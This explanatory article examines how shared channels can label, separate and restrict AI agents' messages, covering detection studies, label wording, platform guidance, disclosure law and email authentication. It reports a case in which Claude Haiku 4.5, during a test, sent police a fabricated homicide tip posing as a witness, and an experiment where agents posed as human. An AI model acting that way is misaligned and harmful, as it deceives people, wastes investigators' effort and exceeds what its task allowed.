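# Giving AI and human messages different levels of trust in shared communication channels

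## Why a message does not show who wrote it

People and AI agents now write to the same inboxes, chat rooms, comment threads and web forms. An agent here is an AI system that acts, including by sending messages, with some independence from whoever started it. The operators of these shared channels can treat the two kinds of sender differently, for example by putting a badge on agents' messages, sorting them into a separate folder, or limiting what actions they can trigger. Most of the methods come from older fields, chiefly email security, record-keeping about where photographs and documents came from, and research on how people respond to on-screen warnings. Operators need these methods because the words of a message are poor evidence of who or what wrote it.

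### A false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in the form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the city's police collect information about open homicides. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model was taking part in a test in which it had to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out, and one page was about a killing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the model as writing, "I may have information regarding this case." The model then claimed to recall someone near the street in question who matched the description, although the site had published no description. The message asked the police to get in touch, but the model had left the name and contact fields blank.

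Anthropic's instructions for the test prohibited logins, new accounts, personal data, purchases and destructive submissions, but did not prohibit sending forms. In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), the company listed four categories of misbehaviour, one of which was Claude submitting sensitive forms that it should not have. The company judged that the cases it had found so far had minimal real-world impact.

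In Philadelphia the impact was small because the tip never reached an investigator. Fortune reports that the site had marked it as spam and never forwarded it. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) says instead that the tip went into police records and only the notification email landed in spam. A designer would want to know which account is right, because only in the first did a filter set aside the tip itself. In neither account did anyone recognise that an AI had written it. A spam filter sorts wanted messages from unwanted ones, so a human witness who typed the same sentences and left no phone number might have had the same result.

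According to Novaknown, Anthropic found the submission in its own test logs on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it. Anthropic told the police on October 7 and published its report on October 9. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the delay in detection and reporting "unacceptable". A detective who had opened the tip during the 81 days before Anthropic told the police might have noticed that there was no description to match. But that would have suggested only that the witness was unreliable, as many human witnesses are.

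### What people can tell from a conversation

A few sentences on a web form give a reader little to go on, but a longer exchange might help. Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*. They recruited 786 adults online and had them chat by text for ten minutes in groups of three. Each group ranked items for winter survival, discussed a moral dilemma about a self-driving car, or invented a film plot. Some groups were all human, and the others included one or two AI agents with names like Kevin and Stuart. The researchers did not tell participants that a teammate might be an AI. Afterwards, each participant marked each teammate as human, AI or "not sure".

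That produced 1,572 judgements. Participants called the AI teammates "AI" 31.7% of the time, and they called the human teammates "AI" 27.6% of the time. The standard way to express such a gap is the sensitivity index of signal detection theory,

$$d' = \Phi^{-1}(H) - \Phi^{-1}(F),$$

where $H$ is the share of AI teammates that people called AI, $F$ is the share of humans that people called AI, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a proportion into a score on the normal curve. Pure guessing gives zero. The participants scored 0.117, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.007 to 0.257. The interval leaves room for a slight real ability, though not a useful one. Even at its upper end, an unbiased judge who faced equal numbers of humans and AIs would be right only about 55% of the time.

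Participants answered "AI" 462 times and were right 217 times, or 47%. The other 245 times, they were judging a human. AI teammates made up 44% of everyone they judged, so an answer of "AI" was little more accurate than a random guess. Individual scores clustered around zero, with no minority of skilled detectors, and people who did better on a test of AI literacy were no better at spotting the AI.

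Yet the transcripts did contain evidence of which teammate was the AI. Yan and colleagues trained a statistical model on features such as vocabulary, tone and timing, then tested it on groups not used in training, each with two humans and one AI. Given one AI teammate and one human teammate chosen at random, the model rated the AI as more likely to be a machine about 98% of the time. When it had to pick one member of each group as the AI, it was right in 95.3% of groups, compared with 33.3% by chance. It did just as well without the timing data.

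When people explained in writing why they had judged something to be an AI, they mentioned speed, repetition and a scripted feel, none of which predicted the right answer well. They also tended to take a chatty style as a sign of a human, although in these conversations it was one of the strongest signs of an AI. Style affected trust more than identity did. AI teammates instructed to be supportive got an average trust rating of 5.57, compared with 5.47 for human teammates and 4.87 for AI teammates instructed to be contrarian. An agreeable manner was enough for AI teammates to be trusted as much as human ones, and whoever writes an agent's prompt can choose its manner.

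Detection was hard in this setting because the participants had no warning and the agents were prompted to use contractions, include small imperfections and pose as human even when asked directly. People who know that agents are present may well do better, as may people who deal with the same agent for months. Still, readers' judgement would matter most when agents are undisclosed, because nobody has to detect an agent that identifies itself.

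The classifier had advantages that it would lack in an ordinary inbox. It learned from the same agents on the same tasks, it had ten minutes of conversation to work from, and every group in the pick-one test contained exactly one AI. The experiment does not show how well it would do on a different model, a different prompt or a two-line email. Such a tool might help a moderator decide where to look, but it is a weak basis for publicly labelling a named person's messages as AI-written. To tell readers where messages come from, a channel therefore needs information from outside the text, such as which account sent the message, what the sending software recorded, or what the channel's rules allow.

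### Five questions behind one badge

Suppose an employee named Maria has an agent that schedules her meetings by reading her calendar, writing to the people she needs to see and booking rooms. The agent sends a supplier the message "Could we move Thursday's call to three o'clock?", which appears with an "AI" badge beside it. The supplier might reasonably want to know any of the following.

1. Which account sent the message? It could be Maria's own address, a separate address for the agent, or an address that merely resembles hers.
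2. What composed the text? Perhaps the agent wrote every word. Perhaps Maria wrote it and the agent fixed her spelling.
3. Did a person review it? This is independent of who composed it. Maria can read and approve a draft she did not write, and she can also set up a rule on Friday that sends a message on Monday which she never sees.
4. Who is answerable for it? If the supplier rearranges a day around the new time and nobody calls, some human or organisation has to put that right. That is the responsible person, here Maria or her employer. It cannot be the agent.
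5. What is the message allowed to cause? A request to move a call can reasonably move a call. A request from the same sender to change the bank details on an invoice should not, by itself, change anything.

The answers vary independently of one another, as a comparison with the Philadelphia tip brings out.

| | Maria writes, the agent corrects her spelling | The agent writes and sends alone from Maria's address | The Philadelphia tip |
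|---|---|---|---|
| Sending account | Maria's | Maria's | None; the name field was blank |
| Composer | Maria, mostly | The agent | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
| Human review | Yes | No | No |
| Answerable | Maria | Maria or her employer | Anthropic |
| Allowed to cause | A new meeting time | A new meeting time | Whatever police do with an anonymous tip |

Under a broad enough rule, the same "AI" badge would go on all three. At best it settles the question about composition, which the supplier probably cares about least. The supplier wants to know whether the call has moved and whom to ring if it hasn't, while a detective wants to know whether there is a witness. Designers therefore have to decide which of the questions a label should cover and how to word it. The last question, about effects, deserves more attention than it usually gets, because the owner of a channel can often settle it without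 knowing the answers to the other four.

### The basic terms, applied to Maria's agent

A *channel* is a route by which messages reach a reader. The supplier's inbox and Maria's company chat are channels, and a direct connection between her agent and the supplier's agent would be another. A *trust level* is what a reader or system may believe or do based on a message because of where it came from. The supplier's calendar might automatically accept a new time from Maria's agent but hold anything about money for a person to review, so the same agent would have two trust levels, depending on what it asks for.

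A *label* is a statement attached to a message or account about who or what produced it, such as "Sent by Maria's scheduling agent". Anyone can type that sentence, so a label alone does not prove where a message came from. *Authentication* is the check that a message comes from the account, domain (the part of an email address after the @ sign) or cryptographic key it names. *Authorisation* is permission to do something. The supplier's mail system may verify that a message came from Maria's agent even if the agent has no authority to agree to a price. A system that treats authentication as authorisation gives every verified sender permissions that nobody decided to grant.

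*Provenance* is the recorded origin and editing history of a piece of content. For the message about Thursday, the record might show that the agent drafted it at 9:02 from Maria's calendar and that Maria changed the hour at 9:10. A provenance record can be accurate even when the content is false. A full record of the Philadelphia tip would have identified the model and the test it was running. The sighting would still have been fictitious, but the police could have discarded the tip quickly.

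*Spoofing* means making a message appear to come from another sender or giving it a label that does not belong to it. A stranger could spoof Maria by writing to the supplier from an address one letter away from hers, or spoof the agent by pasting its label under their own message. The Philadelphia tip is a borderline case. The model did not use anyone else's name, but it posed as someone with knowledge of the killing, according to Rosenberg in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police* (2026), and people who read tips from the public ordinarily assume that a person typed them.

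### Labelling, separating and restricting

A channel's owner can label agents' messages, separate them from people's messages, or restrict what agents can do. A label works only if the reader notices it, understands it and acts on it, and interface experiments give reason to doubt each of those steps. Separation puts agents' messages somewhere else, such as a scheduling folder or a chat room for automated posts. This protects people's attention, but if Maria's agent cancels a meeting an hour beforehand, the notice may sit unread among the routine ones. Restrictions limit what an agent can do, whatever the reader notices. The company might let Maria's agent propose times but not send attachments, or let it write to each outside contact at most once a day.

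All three normally require identifying which messages come from agents. A restriction can avoid that requirement if it applies to everybody. For example, the Philadelphia site could require an officer to speak to the person who sent a tip before anyone acts on it, which would stop tips invented by a model or a malicious neighbour equally well. But it would also shut out witnesses who are too frightened to leave a name, and tip lines exist partly for them.

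How well any of this works depends on the adversary, which is security engineers' term for anyone whose behaviour a design must withstand, whether or not they mean harm. Three adversaries matter here.

The mildest case is an honest sender who forgets to disclose that an AI wrote the message. For example, Maria switches to a new scheduling agent and never thinks about its disclosure line, which is off by default. Software that adds the label automatically prevents this omission.

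A sender who hides AI use is harder to deal with. One of Maria's colleagues in sales has an agent write four hundred "personal" notes, then pastes them into ordinary emails. Authentication succeeds because the account is his, and the automatic label never appears because the agent did not send the emails. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, agents followed instructions to hide that they were AI, and their human teammates did no better than chance at identifying them. A channel can cap the number of messages from each account and penalise concealment when it is discovered, but it can't rely on readers to discover it.

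An outsider may also impersonate a person or an agent, writing to the supplier as Maria, or as Maria's agent, with new bank details. Authentication is the main defence against the outsider, though it does little about the colleague in sales. Whom the outsider impersonates will depend on the channel's rules. Posing as Maria works better if readers discount anything from an agent, and posing as her agent works better if the supplier's calendar automatically accepts the agent's requests.

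These categories can overlap. If labelled messages go to a folder that nobody opens, an honest sender like Maria has a reason to switch the label off and hide the AI's involvement. The Philadelphia tip also fits more than one category. Anthropic behaved most like an honest sender who fails to disclose, since it had nothing to gain from misleading the police and reported the tip once it knew. But the message itself was a stranger's false claim to be a witness. With an agent, the system that chooses the words is separate from the party answerable for them. Anthropic acted in good faith, but the tip went unmarked because nobody at the company knew that it existed.

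## Deciding what a label should say

Five claims cover most of what a label on ordinary correspondence might need to include. They are true under different conditions, and several can be true of the same message.

| Wording | What has to be true | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| "Sent by Maria's scheduling agent" | The agent triggered the sending, and Maria did not press the button for this message | Bookings, automatic notices, replies under a standing rule |
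| "Drafted by AI, reviewed by Maria" | Maria read this exact text and could have changed or stopped it | Replies in which a mistake would cost something |
| "Drafted by AI, not reviewed" | No person read the text before it went out | Summaries, out-of-hours replies, anything the reader should check before acting |
| "Edited with AI" | Maria's own text came first, and the edit left its meaning alone | Cases where the reader is judging the writing itself, such as a job application |
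| "On behalf of Maria" | Maria gave permission for this kind of message and answers for it | Any message that an agent sends to an outsider |

"Reviewed" is the vaguest word in the table, since it can describe anything from a close reading to a click without reading. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), which interpret the EU's AI Act, define it strictly for text published on matters of public interest. Someone with relevant knowledge has to examine the substance deliberately and, at a minimum, check the facts. A spell-check or a cursory approval does not count, and a substantive change by an AI after sign-off cancels the review. That is a strict standard for an email about a room booking, but the condition about later changes is worth keeping everywhere. If Maria approves a draft at 9:10 and the agent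 makes a substantive change at 9:12, the supplier receives a version that nobody has reviewed.

A review can also become outdated. Suppose Maria approves a draft on Friday that offers Thursday at three, and a colleague books that slot over the weekend. On Monday, the label "Reviewed by Maria" is still true even though the offer is wrong. *Honest labels for AI-assisted correspondence*, an essay by someone who sends much of their own mail through agents, describes rechecking the facts in each message just before sending it.

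An "on behalf of" label is also less useful if the reader can't reach the person it names. If Maria leaves the company and her agent keeps running, a label with only her name identifies someone who can no longer fix problems the agent causes. If the label also named her employer, the reader could still contact the company.

### Four messages from Maria

Suppose that Maria's agent now does more than scheduling, and that the supplier receives four messages in one week.

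- On Monday, Maria writes a complaint about a late delivery. An AI tool corrects her spelling and she sends it.
- On Tuesday, she hears that the supplier's father has died. She dictates a note of condolence, and her agent types it out and sends it word for word.
- On Wednesday, the agent drafts an answer about renewing the contract. Maria reads it, changes the quantity and sends it herself.
- On Friday, the agent moves a call under a standing rule. It writes and sends the notice without her.

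A yes-or-no "AI" badge needs a rule for when it appears. Four plausible rules mark four different sets of messages.

| | Any AI involvement | AI composed the text | An agent sent it | Nobody reviewed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complaint | AI | – | – | – |
| Condolence | AI | – | AI | – |
| Contract | AI | AI | – | – |
| Moved call | AI | AI | AI | AI |

If any AI involvement triggers the badge, all four messages carry it, and the supplier can't tell a complaint Maria typed from a notice she has never seen. Most writing software now includes some AI correction, so before long nearly every message would have the badge.

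If the label depends on who sent the message, only the condolence gets one. The supplier could reasonably but wrongly conclude that a machine wrote the condolence, which would hurt, and that Maria wrote the contract terms.

A rule based on who wrote the message fixes that, but it gives the contract and the moved call the same label, although Maria checked only the contract. A rule based on whether a person reviewed the message gives only the moved call a different label, which helps a supplier who wants to know what to double-check, but it doesn't show that an AI drafted the contract terms.

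More specific wording avoids most of this. The complaint needs no label. The condolence note could be labeled "Dictated by Maria, sent by her agent", and if the software can't produce that label, Maria should send the note herself. "Drafted by AI, reviewed by Maria" is accurate for the contract, though she could leave it off because she has adopted the terms as her own. The message about the moved call needs the longest label, something like "Sent by Maria's scheduling agent on her behalf. She has not read this message. To reach her, call this number."

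How much it matters who composed a message depends on the message's purpose. Many people would feel deceived if the agent had drafted the condolence and Maria had sent it after a glance, but few would feel that way about the contract. *Honest labels for AI-assisted correspondence* bases its whole scheme on the question "whose words are these?" Messages that the author writes and sends carry no marker. A genie symbol means the author's words sent by an agent, and a robot symbol means an agent's words written under the author's direction. An earlier version recorded which review process each message had gone through, but the author dropped it because no recipient was asking about that.

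That is one person's experience with personal correspondence, where the words themselves matter a great deal. A supplier with a lorry waiting would probably rather know whether anyone had checked the address. The essay's rule for doubtful cases, "when in doubt, claim less," still suits any scheme. If Maria read only half the draft, the label should not mention review. The essay also describes its author's attempts to write a signature that claimed authorship of messages they had never read, and reports that every attempt contradicted itself.

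### Who sets the label

A label can come from a declaration by the sender's software, from the platform's knowledge of how the message arrived, or from a person who adds it by hand.

Microsoft Teams relies on developers to declare which messages an AI wrote. Microsoft's *Best Practices* for Teams developers recommends calling a function named AddAIGenerated on each outgoing AI-written message, which puts an "AI generated" badge beside it. If the badge is missing, a person may have written the message, or the developer may have left out the call.

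A platform can instead base the label on the access path, the technical route by which the message entered. The essay on honest labels mentions a Slack connector that adds a visible "sent using" tag to messages from the author's agent, whatever signature the author chooses. The sender can't forget to add this tag because it is automatic. But the tag shows only the route, so Maria's dictated condolence and a notice her agent wrote itself would get the same one.

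Labels added by hand can record facts that no server has data on, such as whether Maria dictated the note or read the draft on paper. But they depend on her memory and honesty, and each one takes a little effort, which adds up for someone whose agent sends sixty messages a day.

One marketplace shows how far a declared label and the access path can disagree. In *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, Mehta and Deshkumar (2026) studied RentAHuman.ai, a site launched in February 2026 where AI agents can post tasks and pay people to do them. On February 20 they downloaded all 303 publicly visible postings. Each record had an agentType field describing the poster and an account identifier whose first characters depended on the access path. The path could be an ordinary browser session, a key for the site's API (the interface other programs use), or the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard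 for connecting AI models to outside tools.

Browser sessions accounted for 204 postings, API keys for 52 and MCP for 47, so the two programmatic routes produced 99 postings, or 32.7%. The agentType field read "human" on all 99 of those and on 201 of the 204 browser postings. The remaining three read "other" or "founder". Workers could therefore learn essentially nothing from the field. This pattern could result from deliberate concealment or from a default value that posters never changed.

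The identifier is better evidence because, as Mehta and Deshkumar infer from the login systems, the server assigns it according to how the poster connects, so a poster can't just type a different one. They caution that a programmatic route does not prove that the poster is an autonomous AI, since a person can use an API key directly or approve each step that an MCP-connected model takes. Software can also operate an ordinary browser and look like a human visitor, so they treat 32.7% as a lower bound on programmatic posting. The share posted by AI could be lower, because some unknown part of the 99 may be people with scripts.

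Other clues suggest automation. One MCP account posted 20 tasks with a median gap of 28 seconds, under the display names "User", "Claude" and "AnalogLabor". Some API postings told workers to submit results to 127.0.0.1, the address a computer uses for itself. A worker on another computer couldn't submit anything that way, so a person writing the instructions would be unlikely to include it. But someone running a script over a prepared list of tasks would produce the same rapid timing without AI.

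The marketplace could truthfully print "Posted through an API key" on 52 of these tasks. "Posted by an AI" would be false for some of them, and nobody knows how many. It therefore makes sense for the platform to print the route, which it knows, and for the sender to declare how the message was written and reviewed, which only the sender knows. The label should keep the two separate so that a reader can doubt the declaration without doubting the route. For example, it could say: "Arrived through the scheduling interface. The sender states that a person reviewed it."

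### Slack's advice on names and wording

Slack's *Agent design* guidance for developers goes further than the Teams badge. It recommends naming an agent after its function, such as "Recruit Assistant" or "Deal Desk", because a human first name can make the agent hard to tell from a person. It also recommends a clearly non-human avatar and a description that states what the agent does, such as "Creates issues from Slack threads", rather than what it is.

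When an agent acts with someone's identity, Slack recommends the label "on behalf of [user]", so that recipients know a human authorised the action and an agent performed it. When the user has not reviewed what the agent created, a visible indicator should show that the content is AI-generated and that nobody has reviewed it. Slack thus distinguishes between who acted, who authorised the action, and whether anyone checked the result, which a plain badge does not.

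Software should label a message "on behalf of" someone only after checking that the person authorised the action. Maria's standing rule lets her agent move calls, but she never allowed it to accept price changes. If the software adds "on behalf of Maria" to everything the agent sends, a message accepting a price change will wrongly appear to have her permission.

The guidance also recommends adding a footer to app messages stating that a language model generated the response. The footer is easy to add and gives the developer some protection, but if the same warning appears under a meeting time and under legal advice, it doesn't help readers decide which to check.

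Slack recommends explicit confirmation before an agent sends, creates or deletes something, but warns that asking about every action trains people to click through without reading. Asking Maria to review more messages can therefore make the label "reviewed by Maria" less reliable. Her company would do better to ask for her approval on contract terms and let the meeting notices go out marked as unreviewed.

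### Legal duties to disclose an interaction

Disclosure laws impose two kinds of duty that are easy to confuse. One is to tell people that they are dealing with an AI, and the other is to mark or label what an AI has made. A scheduling email from an AI can fall under both, and a different company may have to comply with each.

In the EU, both duties come from Article 50 of the AI Act, which has applied since August 2, 2026. The Act distinguishes a provider, which develops an AI system and offers it under its own name, from a deployer, which uses one professionally. The provider is responsible for the interaction duty in Article 50(1). According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, breaches of Article 50 can lead to fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

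The Commission's guidelines apply the duty to agents that manage correspondence, make bookings or negotiate. These agents must disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they act. If a provider can't tell in advance whether an agent will interact with people, it must design the agent to identify itself wherever such contact is reasonably likely. An AI label at the top of an agent's email is one of the guidelines' examples of suitable notice. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but national authorities will use them.

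The company that sells the scheduling agent therefore has to make it disclose that it is an AI when it moves Maria's call. If her employer built the agent in-house, the employer is the provider and has that duty. The contract reply needs no such notice, because the guidelines exempt AI output that a person has properly reviewed and sent as the main party to the conversation. The exemption doesn't apply if someone merely could have stepped in. The guidelines fit the dictated condolence least well, because the words are Maria's but the supplier may be dealing with the agent if he replies.

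The wording has to be plain. Under the guidelines, a generic reference to an "assistant" is not enough on its own, so an agent that followed Slack's advice and called itself "Recruit Assistant" would still need a clearer notice. A sentence in the terms and conditions, hidden metadata, or a remark that the system "uses LLMs" is also insufficient. One prominent notice before the first interaction is usually enough, but the agent must also say it is an AI whenever someone asks.

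Providers can omit the notice where it is obvious that the other party is an AI. Under the guidelines this exception is narrow, but it covers an internal assistant used by properly trained staff. Maria's colleagues might therefore see no notice from an agent that has to tell the supplier it is an AI.

American disclosure duties come largely from the states and are narrower. California's bot law, in force since July 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead someone about its artificial identity in order to deceive them into a commercial transaction or influence their vote. Anyone who clearly discloses the bot is not liable. As enacted, the law defines a bot as an automated account where all or substantially all of the actions are not the result of a person. Maria's colleague in sales, who pastes four hundred AI-written notes into his own email, probably falls outside that definition because he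 sends each one himself.

Utah's law, as amended in 2025, requires a business to disclose its AI when a consumer clearly asks whether they are dealing with a human. In certain high-risk dealings with licensed occupations, disclosure is required even if the consumer doesn't ask. Maine's 2025 law requires clear notice when a chatbot used in trade and commerce could lead a reasonable consumer to believe it is human. California's test depends on what the operator intended, but a business that never thought about labels could break Maine's rule without meaning to deceive anyone.

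### Legal duties to mark content

Article 50(2) of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form and to make it detectable as AI-generated. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) gave providers of systems on the market before August 2, 2026 until December 2 of that year to comply, so the duty now covers both old and new systems.

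Standard editing is exempt from marking. The Commission interprets this to include spelling, grammar and light polishing, and the guidelines also list translation and transcription as exempt. Summaries and rewrites that change style, structure and meaning need marking. Maria's corrected complaint is therefore exempt, and her dictated condolence most likely is too. The contract reply is not exempt, because an AI drafted it and Article 50(2) has no exception for human review. The supplier could receive a message that needs no visible notice, even though the provider had to mark its text invisibly. Such a mark may not survive when someone copies plain text from one program to another, but that is a separate technical problem.

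Article 50(4) requires deployers to visibly label deepfakes and text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. A publisher can leave such text unlabelled if a person has reviewed it and someone takes editorial responsibility. The guidelines do not treat private correspondence or internal company messages as published, so none of Maria's four messages needs this label.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a voluntary code of practice on June 10. Companies can use it to show that they comply with the duties about content, but it does not cover the duty about interaction. The code comes with optional icons. eWeek's *EU Sets Rules Roadmap for Deepfake, AI Content Labels* describes versions for fully AI-generated and partially modified content, as well as a basic AI marker. None of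 them shows whether a person reviewed the content.

A platform that only carries other people's AI-generated content is not a deployer, so Article 50 does not require it to label anything, though the guidelines strongly encourage it to preserve any markings that arrive with the content. Most of what this section recommends to channel owners is therefore a design choice that the law allows but does not require.

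China gives platforms more responsibility for labelling. The Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued labelling measures in March 2025 that took effect on September 1. Services that generate text, images, audio or video have to add labels that people can perceive and labels in the file's metadata. Platforms that distribute content then word their own labels according to the evidence. If the metadata identify a file as AI-generated, the platform labels it as AI-generated. If the metadata don't but the uploader declares AI use, the platform labels it as possibly AI-generated. If the platform has only detected traces of generation, it labels the file as suspected AI-generated content. RentAHuman.ai could have used the same approach with its account identifiers.

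California's AI Transparency Act is also about content. As enacted, it requires large providers to mark images, video and audio, but not text, so it would not apply to an email from Maria's agent. A 2025 amendment moved its start to August 2, 2026.

### How disclosure changes readers' opinions

The EU's stated aim is to help people calibrate their trust. Experiments on workplace messages suggest that disclosure does affect trust, though much of the effect is on the reader's opinion of the sender.

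The University of Florida's *Is writing with AI at work undermining your credibility?* describes a survey of 1,100 professionals by Anthony Coman and Peter Cardon. Participants evaluated versions of a congratulatory message and were told that the writer had used low, medium or high AI assistance. When a supervisor had used little assistance, 83% considered the supervisor sincere, compared with 40% to 52% when assistance was high. The share who found the message professional fell from 95% to between 69% and 73%. Participants judged their own AI use more leniently, rating it about the same at every level.

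A congratulation is a hard case for AI because its value lies largely in someone having made the effort to write it. The researchers suggest that reminders and factual announcements lose less value when they come from AI. This is plausible, but the figures for the congratulation can't establish it. The versions of the congratulation were also worded differently, so part of the gap may come from the wording rather than from participants' beliefs about who wrote it.

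The university's summary adds that employees can often detect AI-generated content. The survey is poor evidence for that, because participants were told how much AI the writer had used. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, participants were not told and did no better than chance.

Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The transparency dilemma*, tested disclosure more broadly, in thirteen experiments where participants judged supervisors, subordinates, professors, analysts, designers and investment funds, some of whom disclosed using AI. Participants consistently placed less trust in those who disclosed AI use. Students' trust in a professor fell by about 16% when the professor disclosed using AI for grading, and clients' trust in a graphic designer who disclosed using AI fell by about 20%.

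Trust fell however the disclosure was worded and whether it was voluntary or compulsory, though it fell less among people who liked technology. Schilke and Reimann attribute the loss to a perceived lack of legitimacy, because readers see AI use as a departure from how the work should be done. Being exposed by someone else reduced trust more than disclosing voluntarily. This is the best argument for an honest sender to disclose, but it depends on a real chance of exposure.

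A label can also change how carefully people check the work. Krass's *Adding AI to the Org Chart?* describes a study by Emma Wiles and colleagues, who recruited 1,261 managers, directors and executives in human resources and finance and obtained 813 reliable responses. Participants had 20 minutes to review five documents containing errors. The researchers attributed the documents to an unnamed AI tool, a human team member named Alex, or an AI team member named Alex-3.

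The differences were not statistically significant across the whole sample. But among managers whose organisations already had AI "employees", those who reviewed Alex-3's work monitored it 16% less intensely than those who reviewed the unnamed tool's work. They also relied more on further review by others and shifted accountability from themselves to the AI.

This evidence is only suggestive. Researchers who look at enough subgroups will find an effect in one of them by luck, and organisations that put agents on the organisation chart may differ from others in many ways. The direction of the effect does fit an anecdote from the interviews. One manager's organisation has an agent called Kevin, and when something goes wrong people ask why Kevin made a mistake, although nobody can hold Kevin to account. If the label were "Kevin, an agent run by the payroll team", they would at least know whom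 to ask. Calling it "Payroll agent" would also follow Slack's advice about names.

Joe McNamee of EU DisinfoLab, which studies disinformation, told Tech Policy Press that content can influence people even after they find out it is AI-made (*Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). A label identifying a message's origin also doesn't show whether the message is accurate. If Maria's agent gets the time wrong, the supplier might trust her less for using an agent and still turn up at the wrong hour.

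### The incentive to hide AI use

Put these findings together and an honest sender has a problem. Let $D$ be the trust a sender loses by disclosing AI use, $E$ the trust lost if someone else exposes it, and $p$ the probability of exposure. A sender who cares only about reputation does better by hiding whenever

$$pE < D, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad p < \frac{D}{E}.$$

If exposure does twice as much harm as disclosure, hiding is the better choice as long as the chance of exposure is below one half. The factor of two is only an illustration, but the chance of exposure through the text alone seems to be far below one half. In the experiment by Yan and colleagues, an agent that hid its nature attracted only about four percentage points more suspicion than a person who had nothing to hide.

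Discounting labelled messages harms readers as well as senders. If careful people disclose their AI use and careless people don't, the labelled messages in an inbox will come disproportionately from careful people, and readers who learn to discount them will be discounting the wrong messages.

A platform can raise $p$ by deriving labels from the access path. Anything sent through an agent's own connection is then labeled automatically, so Maria can't forget the label or choose to leave it off. Her colleague in sales can still avoid the label by copying the agent's text into an ordinary email. The effort of copying each message may deter someone with four thousand notes to send, though perhaps not someone with forty.

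An organisation can also raise $E$ by punishing concealment. But a large penalty multiplied by a tiny chance of exposure is still small, and suspicion based on style would fall on innocent people almost as often as on guilty ones. Penalties make more sense where there is a record, such as a log showing that an agent sent a message declared as "written by me".

A third reply is to lower $D$ by making labels narrower. In the University of Florida survey, most people still thought a supervisor was sincere after using a little AI help. If a single badge covers all AI use, a supervisor who only fixed some grammar can get the same reaction as one who generated the whole message. A label such as "Edited with AI" at least lets readers tell the two apart. Narrower labels may only help so much, though, since changing the wording of a disclosure did not remove the loss of trust in Schilke and Reimann's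 experiments.

The EU instead exempts reviewed messages from disclosure when a person has adopted them as their own, so Maria's contract reply needs no label. But the exemption also lets anyone who clicks "approve" without reading avoid the label, so a channel that uses it should keep a record of what the reviewer saw and when.

Some of the lost trust is deserved, and a designer should not try to restore it. An employee who learns that a manager's congratulations came from a one-line prompt may be right to consider them less sincere. The supplier has no comparable reason to think less of Maria because software rescheduled a call. A channel could therefore label routine notices by default, so that no one has to admit to using an agent for them, and let senders decide whether to label personal messages.

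## Authenticating the sender, with email as the model

A channel has to authenticate the sender before it can rely on a label. Email has a long public record of such checks. It began with none, and mail operators have added several since the early 2000s, partly to close gaps that earlier ones left.

### Why SPF and DKIM miss the address a reader sees

An email carries two sets of addresses, like a letter inside an envelope. Mail servers deliver the message using the outer set, which contains the recipient's address and a return address called MAIL FROM. The inner set includes the From line, which the reader sees. *Forward Pass* (Liu, Akiwate and colleagues, 2023) explains that servers don't use the inner set for routing, and that the two sets can differ for harmless reasons such as forwarding.

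Suppose Maria works for Brightmill, a company that owns the domain brightmill.example, and an outsider owns quickpost.example. In the original mail system, the outsider could write Maria's address in the From line and no server would check it.

The Sender Policy Framework (SPF) checks which server delivered the message.

1. Brightmill publishes a list of the servers that may send its mail. It puts the list in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's public directory of domain names.
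2. When a message arrives, the receiving server reads the domain in the MAIL FROM address and looks up that domain's list.
3. If the server that delivered the message is on the list, SPF passes.

DomainKeys Identified Mail (DKIM) checks a cryptographic signature.

1. Brightmill's mail system signs the body and a chosen set of header fields with a private key, and adds the name of the signing domain.
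2. The receiving server fetches the matching public key from that domain's DNS records.
3. If the signature is valid, someone with the domain's private key signed the message and nobody has altered the signed parts since.

Neither check compares the domain it verifies with the one in the From line. The outsider can publish a server list for quickpost.example, use that domain in the MAIL FROM address, sign the message with the domain's key, and still write maria@brightmill.example in the From line. SPF and DKIM both correctly pass for quickpost.example, a domain the supplier may never see.

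### How alignment closes the gap

Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC) adds the missing comparison. Let $f$ be the domain in the From line. Let $A$ be the set of authenticated domains, which contains the MAIL FROM domain if SPF passed and the signing domain of every valid DKIM signature. Then

$$\text{DMARC pass} \iff R(f)\ \wedge\ \exists\, a \in A : a \sim f,$$

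where $R(f)$ means that a DMARC record in the DNS applies to $f$, and $a \sim f$ means that the two domains are aligned. Under strict alignment they must be identical. Under relaxed alignment they need only share an organisational domain, the topmost name under the same organisation's control. For example, mail.brightmill.example and brightmill.example are aligned in the relaxed sense but not in the strict one. Herr and Levine (2026), in *Domain-Based Message Authentication, Reporting, and Conformance (DMARC)*, note that nearly all domain owners find relaxed alignment sufficient.

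The outsider's message now fails, because $A$ contains only quickpost.example. One aligned domain is enough for a pass, so a genuine message from Brightmill can still pass if either SPF or DKIM fails.

Brightmill's DMARC record also states what Brightmill would like receivers to do with mail that fails the check. The options are "none" (no preference), "quarantine" (treat the message as suspicious) and "reject", but receivers make the final decision. Brightmill can ask them for regular reports on mail that uses its domain, which might reveal that someone in sales has signed up for an agent service that sends in Brightmill's name without proper authentication.

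A pass means only that the domain's owner authorised its use. Herr and Levine stress that it implies nothing about the message's value or the owner's character, and that the check doesn't cover the part of the address before the @ sign. The supplier learns that the message came from Brightmill, but has to rely on Brightmill's mail server to stop a colleague from writing as Maria.

### What changed in May 2026

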